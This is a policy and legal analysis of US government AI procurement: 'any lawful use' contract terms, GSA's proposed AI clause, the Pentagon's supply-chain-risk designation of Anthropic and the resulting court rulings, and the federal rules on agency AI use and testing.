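A contract that allows any lawful use adds almost no limit, because the government already has to obey the law. A specific prohibition can rule out uses that the law permits. Suppose an agency buys a year of phone location records and asks a model to run Carson's search for people who visited the mosque. The agency probably needs no warrant under current law, so the "lawful" standard allows the search. A contract that forbade bulk analysis of Americans' personal data would prohibit it, even if a court upheld the purchase.

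The standards also differ in who decides whether a use is allowed. The agency's own lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and on a classified programme their opinion may stay secret and never come before a court. A developer that suspects a use is illegal would have to argue constitutional or intelligence law with its customer, whereas an argument over a named prohibition is mostly about what the agency did. The executive can also rewrite its directives and orders without Congress, so the range of lawful uses can grow during a contract.

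Prohibitions on named uses have weaknesses too. "Mass domestic surveillance" has no standard meaning in US law, so a contract that used the term without defining it would invite the same disputes. The developer also can't object to a breach until it detects one, and detection is difficult on a classified network.

The Pentagon replies, as Michael argues, that elected governments, not suppliers, should set the limits on military power. OpenAI makes a version of this argument, saying that the only good path forward is for AI companies to work closely with the democratic process. Supplier limits could also be impractical, since a commander who uses several models could face different company rules for each. Even Khlaaf, who fears the loss of safeguards, is uneasy about private companies making wartime decisions that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

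This is a strong argument against letting a supplier choose which lawful missions an army carries out. It is a weaker defense of the January directive, because Congress did not write it and Warren's letters suggest that legislators cannot read the contracts that apply it. Accountable officials had also accepted Anthropic's limits when the Pentagon signed them in 2025.

The democratic argument is also no reason to dismiss a warning that a product is unfit for a job, because the Pentagon's authority to accept a risk doesn't make the product more reliable. A developer that says its model makes too many mistakes to select targets is giving technical advice, which a buyer would normally want. According to Reuters, the Pentagon wants to keep its flexibility despite developers' warnings against powering weapons with unreliable AI.

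### The GSA clause for civil agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government, partly through a large catalogue of standing contracts that agencies can order from. On 6 March 2026, it proposed adding a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001, to those contracts. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have extended the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies and in one respect gone further.

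The clause would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce output or carry out an analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including those of a developer that had no direct contract with GSA. The contractor would have been responsible for that developer's compliance.

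The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier could apparently keep refusals that a model learned in training, but might have to switch off a separate filter that enforced its usage policy. Many of the most reliable protections against models helping with biological weapons are filters of this kind. A developer could argue that such a filter is a safety measure and not a discretionary policy, but the draft defined neither term.

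This sentence could have triggered the contract-conflict clause in SB 53 for a California developer that sold directly to GSA. Suppose Halden's published framework promises a biological weapons filter in every product, and GSA's clause forbids refusals based on company policy. If GSA treated the filter as discretionary, Halden could not obey both, and the contract would override California's requirement to follow the framework. Because GSA's clause was standard, it could have weakened the state safety law across many contracts. Halden would not get this exemption if it sold through a reseller.

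The draft also included an "eyes off" rule, under which a supplier's staff could look at government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. There are good privacy reasons for this, since agencies handle tax records and medical files, but it would have left developers little room to check officials' requests for misuse.

Other parts of the draft added protections:

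- Suppliers had to report security incidents within 72 hours. The definition came from federal information security law, so it suited stolen data better than a model that gave dangerous advice.
- They had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakened a model's guardrails.
- Agencies needed a way to oversee the system and trace the steps behind its answers.
- The government could run its own tests, including for safety, and suspend a system until the supplier had fixed its problems.

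An agency and its supplier could also revise the licence and the rule on refusals for a particular order. An agency could therefore have agreed to keep a developer's filters, but the developer would have had to ask each time.

Suppliers objected to both the content and the process. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA introduced the clause through a routine update of the catalogue instead of the usual rulemaking, with very little time for comments. After companies asked for more time, GSA left the clause out of its spring update, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

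GSA published a much narrower version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the main changes.

| Subject | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data, except for incidental use and common commercial products |
| Government's right to use the model | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
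| Foreign AI | A ban that extends to components | A duty to maximise the use of models under US control |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The main contractor answers for them all | Separate clauses for four roles, from the model's developer to the seller of the finished product |
| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Ideological neutrality | A contractor that fails may have to pay the cost of removing its system | The contractor pays only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice |

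The narrower licence is the most important change for safety. If an agency orders a model for summarising public comments on a farming rule, it can no longer claim a contractual right to use the same model for immigration enforcement. It would need a new order, which gives the developer a chance to negotiate limits. Crowell & Moring do not list the rule against refusals among the terms that GSA removed. If that rule survived, a developer could still have trouble keeping its filters for the work the agency ordered.

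Most of the other changes protect suppliers' property and limit their costs, as the companies had asked. The companies won these changes because GSA published its draft, so the whole industry could object to the same text. The Pentagon instead negotiated with each developer in private, and a company that refused its terms risked losing the work to a competitor.

In its comments of 3 August, the PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but said the duties that contractors must pass on to developers were unworkable for open-weight models. A contractor can download such a model without dealing with its developer, so the two may have no contract in which to include those duties. The association also asked for the clause to take effect in phases.

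The June text is still a proposal. GSA (2026) said it wanted feedback before deciding whether to adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or as a deviation, an agency's departure from the standard procurement rules. Comments closed on 3 August. The clause will bind no one until GSA takes one of those steps or an agency writes the wording into its own contract.

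## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings

A supplier that insists on its own restrictions risks losing the contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon went further with Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. The Pentagon used the designation to shut Anthropic out of other contractors' work for the military, and for a few weeks it also claimed the power to stop those contractors from doing any business with the company. One federal court has struck the designation down as unlawful retaliation, while another has upheld it under a second statute.

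### Two prohibitions and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic let military customers use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

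The conflict began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", the standard that Hegseth made mandatory in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei, its chief executive, told Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law never addressed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

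Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat conflicted with the first, since it treated Claude as indispensable rather than too dangerous to use.

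Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The government responded within days:

- **27 February.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
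- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal determination.
- **4 March.** Anthropic received notice of it. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".
- **5 March.** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contracts.

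Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry exposed military networks to attack. That law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and heads of civilian agencies can also use it.

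| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | To surveil, "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
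| Where a supplier can challenge the decision | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the 2018 law gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction, so Anthropic could not bring both challenges in California. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

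The older statute limits court review when the Pentagon restricts disclosure of its reasons, although Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the limit. In this case the Pentagon filed its whole record publicly. If a future Secretary kept the reasons secret, a developer could find its exclusion harder to challenge.

### The government's argument about dependence

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" over the military, and that it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if it objected to a mission. In later declarations he gave two examples. Anthropic's leaders had allegedly said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions, and one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Anthropic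 did not try to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

The underlying concern is reasonable. A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work, and can't stop to negotiate with the supplier. It is also hard to inspect what a model has learned, so a customer has to partly trust the developer that a new version contains no hidden limits. D.C. Circuit judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took this concern seriously at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box".

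The Pentagon's case became narrower as the lawsuits went on. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access or change a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, so its case rested only on distrust of the company.

Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else because it distrusted the company. The Pentagon's need for a public finding that Anthropic endangered national security is less clear. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supplied. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and that existing rules on excluding contractors appear to cover subcontractors as well. The President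 has since addressed the fear of interference more directly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. Her main finding was that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it.

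To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government mostly disputed the first and third points. It argued that a company negotiating a contract is doing business, not expressing an opinion. Lin disagreed because Amodei had argued publicly about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and war.

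Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced the designation. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Once a company has shown such evidence, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found that the government had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance, and officials raised no supply chain concerns until the dispute became public.

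Some evidence supports the government's version. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract term. That suggests Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting the term, whatever it said in public. Lin answered that the government had undermined this account by telling her it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the contract's terms. She also noted that news reports about the dispute had begun before Hegseth's threat.

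Lin found further faults that did not depend on motive:

- **The definition.** She read 10 U.S.C. 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". A supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn.
- **The procedure.** The law requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures and to explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth asserted that none was available but discussed none. The Pentagon's rules also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.
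- **Notice.** Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted, although nothing urgent prevented one.
- **The ban on doing business.** The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors all commercial activity with Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) notes that her final judgment cancelled the designation before her but left the second in place.

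### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start, refusing in April to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict.

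On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas's opinion, which Rao joined, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's presence in its systems as a national security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the two judges relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The known example from Lin's case is milder than this suggests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

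On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. But in its brief to the court, Anthropic (2026) stated that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, sixteen days after Hegseth signed it.

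The judges disagreed most sharply about whether someone must intend harm to be a supply chain risk. According to CCIA, the majority held that intent to harm is not required, writing that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It took "manipulate" to mean to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" to mean to decline to grant or allow. Under these readings, a supplier that controls what its product will do and declines to allow some uses can meet the definition even if it acts openly and in good faith.

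Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute as targeting "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The majority has a respectable argument from the text. Congress put "maliciously" only before "introduce unwanted function", which suggests that it chose not to require a bad motive for the rest of the list. The 2018 law also refers to "any person", where the 2010 law requires an adversary. And if a model refuses an order in combat, the soldiers who depend on it are in the same danger whatever the developer's reasons.

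Henderson's reading still seems better. "Or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts usually take a general phrase like this to cover more things of the same kind. The majority's definitions are also so broad that they would cover ordinary business. For example, a company that sells the Army mapping software with a limit of 500 users controls how its product works and declines to allow more users, but nobody would normally call that a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

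The majority greatly weakened the definition, which was the main limit a court could enforce without second-guessing military judgment. The majority could reply that an ordinary licence limit would still fail the statute's other tests, because the Secretary must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security. But judges defer heavily to the Pentagon on whether an exclusion is necessary.

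### What the Pentagon can do now

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems, including the parts that contractors build or supply. It cannot use the older designation, which Lin cancelled, or forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also found that eight agencies outside the Pentagon, including the Treasury and the State Department, acted unlawfully when they dropped Claude on the President's order. Those agencies may still choose another supplier for lawful reasons.

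The limits of the surviving exclusion matter to contractors whose engineers use Claude every day. In the California case, the Justice Department said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Those assurances concerned the designation that Lin later cancelled, so a cautious contractor would want the Pentagon to repeat them for the one that remains.

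The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a danger. In April the company discussed its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it, according to news reports that Lin cited. But Constantin reports that in September Michael said the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. A later court victory would clear the company's name and reopen the market to it, but would not by itself bring that work back.

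On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions, including Lin's.

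The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's decision make a rehearing more likely than usual.

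The government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her final judgment. It would normally have had 60 days to do so.

### Keeping a safety term after the rulings

A developer can still refuse a term it considers unsafe, and no court has ordered one to supply a model on the Pentagon's conditions. But if the Secretary decides that a restriction endangers national security, the developer can now lose both the contract in dispute and its place in products that other companies sell to the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its defence-related revenue by at least half and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The remaining exclusion is narrower and should cost Anthropic less, but a similar one might put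 a smaller developer that depended on defence work out of business.

Lin's ruling offers other developers limited protection. It shows that officials who punish a company for its public statements can lose in court, especially if they announce their motives on social media. But her decision does not bind other judges, and a Secretary can avoid her court by using only the 2018 law. Every challenge under that law goes to the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling remains the precedent unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

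The ruling also gives developers an awkward incentive to avoid technical control over their models. As Henderson described the majority's logic, a contractor becomes a risk when it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A written promise that the developer cannot enforce would therefore be safer for the developer but less useful to everyone else. OpenAI says the Pentagon lets it control its own filters, but the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's prohibitions too. Under the majority's reading, a later Secretary could object to the filters and cite OpenAI's control of them as the risk.

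A developer can reduce the danger by settling such terms, and how to end the arrangement if the two sides disagree, before the military depends on its model. Amodei's offers to help with a transition did not prevent the designation, but a written duty to keep the service running during that period would at least address the Pentagon's fear of suddenly losing it.

The two prohibitions existed only in Anthropic's own policy, and neither court ruled on a statutory safety duty. The decisions therefore do not let the Pentagon exempt a developer from SB 53 or the EU AI Act. An excluded developer still owes the same duties for the models it sells to others.

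The rulings leave open what would happen if a developer had a legal reason to refuse. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, refuses to remove its biological weapons filter because of the promise in its framework. If only the effect on the military matters, Halden's legal reason for refusing would not protect it from exclusion. California's contract-conflict clause would weaken Halden's position further, since signing the contract would release it from that promise.

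Duties to test a model, secure its weights or report incidents are less exposed, because they would be hard to call manipulation or denial even under the majority's broad definitions.

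## Whether the government's own AI rules fill the gap

Defenders of the exclusions point out that public buyers have their own AI rules. In the United States, most of these come from the White House or the Pentagon, which can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. These rules mainly govern how an agency uses AI after buying it, while the duties that a government sale can weaken cover how a developer tests, secures and reports on its model.

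| Rule | Whom it binds | Main demand | Who can relax it | National security systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Testing, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses | The agency's chief AI officer | Excluded |
| OMB memos M-25-22 and M-26-04 | Federal buyers, and suppliers through their contracts | Terms on performance, data and political neutrality | OMB, by revising the memos | Excluded |
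| 2024 national security memorandum and framework | Defence and intelligence agencies | A list of prohibited uses, and safeguards for risky ones | President Trump rescinded both in June 2026 | Covered until then |
| NSPM-11, the June 2026 replacement | Defence and intelligence agencies | Fast adoption, testing, and no supplier control over deployed systems | Agency heads can keep a non-compliant supplier for up to a year | Covered |
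| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department | Senior review of autonomous weapons | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need | Weapons only |
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | The Pentagon, and later its AI suppliers | Protection against theft and tampering | The Pentagon decides how strict to be | Covered |

### The OMB memos

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that could significantly affect the public. They must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff and give people a way to appeal. If the risk remains too high, they must stop using it. The Biden-era memo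 that M-25-21 replaced also required agencies to reduce algorithmic discrimination and let people opt out of AI decisions, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025).

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards, but only after finding that the safeguard would seriously impede a critical operation. The agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

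M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes classified networks. The Army must therefore follow the memo when it uses AI to sort job applications on an ordinary office network, but not when it runs a model on a classified one.

The other two memos concern purchasing and have the same gap. M-25-22 sets out how agencies should buy AI and emphasises competition and tracking how well products perform, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. M-26-04 carries out President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI". It requires that the language models agencies buy be truthful and politically neutral, and that agencies ask suppliers for basic documentation about them.

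M-26-04 has already changed contracts. Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the Department of Energy makes political neutrality a condition of award and payment, and that the department's clause binds subcontractors at every level. A developer can therefore owe this duty without signing a federal contract. OMB could use the same method to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities or protect model weights, but has used it for political neutrality instead.

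### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards to their high-impact AI or stop using it. With limited exceptions they must also list their AI uses every year, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), so outsiders can partly check the results. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what happened when its journalists asked 28 agencies about their compliance:

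- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies. It withdrew four others from service.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had finished an independent review.
- The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The safeguards then no longer applied to them.
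- Five departments had not posted updated inventories: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security. Homeland Security uses a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, in law enforcement operations.

Almost no agency used a waiver. The Department of Energy reported one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact. The rarity of waivers may reflect good compliance, but relabelling a tool as not high-impact is also easier than getting a waiver, because it removes all the safeguards at once. The new label may well be right for an office assistant, but it would be more worrying on a tool that picks out people to arrest.

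The memo has made some agencies document and withdraw risky tools. But it has had the most effect at civilian agencies that were willing to comply, and outsiders could see the failures only because the inventories are public. Agencies were also slow to learn from their own contracts. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department and three civilian agencies and recommended that all four require staff to collect lessons systematically, and they agreed.

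### The rescinded list of prohibited uses

The government originally excluded national security systems with a promise of separate rules. OMB (2024) explained that President Biden's 2023 AI order had left these systems to a national security memorandum, which would require its own risk management. Biden signed that memorandum in October 2024.

The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) prohibited some uses of AI and required minimum safeguards for other high-impact ones. It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A chief AI officer could waive the minimum safeguards. The list of prohibited uses was the closest thing the government had to a developer's usage policy, and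 it applied on classified networks.

President Trump rescinded the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The principle of human control over nuclear decisions remains in statute because Congress endorsed it in a policy statement in the 2025 defence act. The rest of the public list has no direct replacement. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this adds little because the law already forbids unlawful surveillance. EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

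This criticism is fair on surveillance but overlooks the new memorandum's testing requirements. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable and controllable, and the memorandum defines control as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Defence and intelligence leaders had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI. A new policy on AI in national security systems was due on 3 September, and it should be consistent "to the extent appropriate" with civilian guidance such as M-25-21. If officials take that instruction seriously, the civilian safeguards could reach many of the systems that OMB leaves out. But the qualifier leaves them free to omit safeguards they find inconvenient, and a classified annex will contain further rules that the public cannot read.

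NSPM-11 is strictest towards suppliers. It bans unapproved changes to AI that troops depend on and directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers. However, the memorandum defines "AI incident response" without using the term again, and it does not expressly require a developer to report a dangerous failure.

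### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless an exemption applies, as DoD ManTech describes. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

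The January 2023 version of the directive is the latest public one. It is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly reviews could keep the directive up to date with the technology, or give the Pentagon a regular chance to loosen it.

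The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so much of what frontier models do for the military falls outside the senior review. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that Claude proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran through the Maven system. If a person approves each target, the model is probably not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if that person has only seconds to decide. CSIS argues that the whole software chain leading to a strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive also contains no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

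Outsiders also cannot tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. They were still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

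### The defence authorisation acts

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and only another statute can undo its provisions. It has mostly used these acts to ask for information about autonomous weapons. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act amends those reporting rules to cover waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records. Congress can learn that the Deputy Secretary waived a review, but it has not removed the power to waive one.

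Section 1513 of the 2026 act comes closest to replacing a developer's duty. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, supply-chain weaknesses, tampering and theft. The Pentagon must then put the framework into its procurement rules, so companies that develop or host AI for the military have to follow it. This could protect model weights better than SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own security measures.

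But the act set no deadline for the framework, though it required a progress report to Congress in June 2026. Suppliers have no new duty until the Pentagon adds the requirements to its procurement rules or their contracts. Because the section is about security, it would help stop spies from stealing Halden's biodefence model, but it does not require Halden to find out what the model might help an authorised user do.

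Section 1533 of the same act creates a Pentagon team to develop a common method for assessing the department's AI models. The method is due in 2027, but the January 2026 strategy already calls for putting new models into military use within 30 days of their public release.

### Audits of the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme

In M-25-21, OMB refers agencies with national security systems to other guidance, including the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI plan. The plan divides the work of making military AI safe and lawful into 64 tasks. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's October 2026 audit of the programme, counted 378 AI uses that the department had reported internally.

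The auditors found that 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026, nearly four years after the plan began (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. The council meant to settle problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

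The DoD Office of Inspector General had already reported such delays in November 2024. It found that two key policy documents were still drafts as of June 2024, which left the AI office's role unclear to the rest of the department. In August 2025, the AI office also stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary and moved under the research chief.

The Pentagon has also changed what "Responsible AI" means. The programme began as a way to make AI trustworthy. GAO notes that under the January 2026 strategy, it now includes using models without the developer's usage policy limits on lawful military work.

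GAO's figures measure administrative work and do not show that any model is unsafe. A combat unit may test its tools thoroughly even if headquarters has not finished a plan. But people who argue that these rules can replace developers' duties need evidence that somebody is applying them, and the best public evidence shows a small office that is behind schedule.

### Why an agency's duties cannot replace a developer's

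OMB describes M-25-21 as governing "only agencies' own use of AI". Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs uses Halden's commercial model to read colonoscopy images. The department must test whether the model misses tumours and give patients a way to appeal. It does not have to check whether the same model would help a stranger design a pathogen, or whether thieves could copy the weights from Halden's data centre. SB 53 and the EU AI Act assign that kind of work to the developer because a failure could hurt people who have never dealt with the department.

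An agency can also find problems that a developer would miss. Halden, for example, cannot tell from its own tests whether tired officers will approve every target its model suggests. So the government has good reason to keep its rules on use, but an agency that follows all of them can still use a model that nobody has tested for loss of control.

Most agencies could not do the developer's testing anyway. Tillipman points out that their buyers generally lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information to assess a frontier model's cyber abilities. These agencies need either the developer's results or a central testing body.

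### Federal testing of frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the closest the United States has to such a body. Since 2024, it and its predecessor have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test the companies' models before and after release. In May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. CAISI also agreed in March to help evaluate AI on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out models.

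Under these agreements, government experts who are not a model's buyers can examine it. But the agreements are voluntary, and the public now learns less from them. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order.

That order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes it as a framework for assessing their cyber capabilities. It works in four steps:

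1. Officials develop a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
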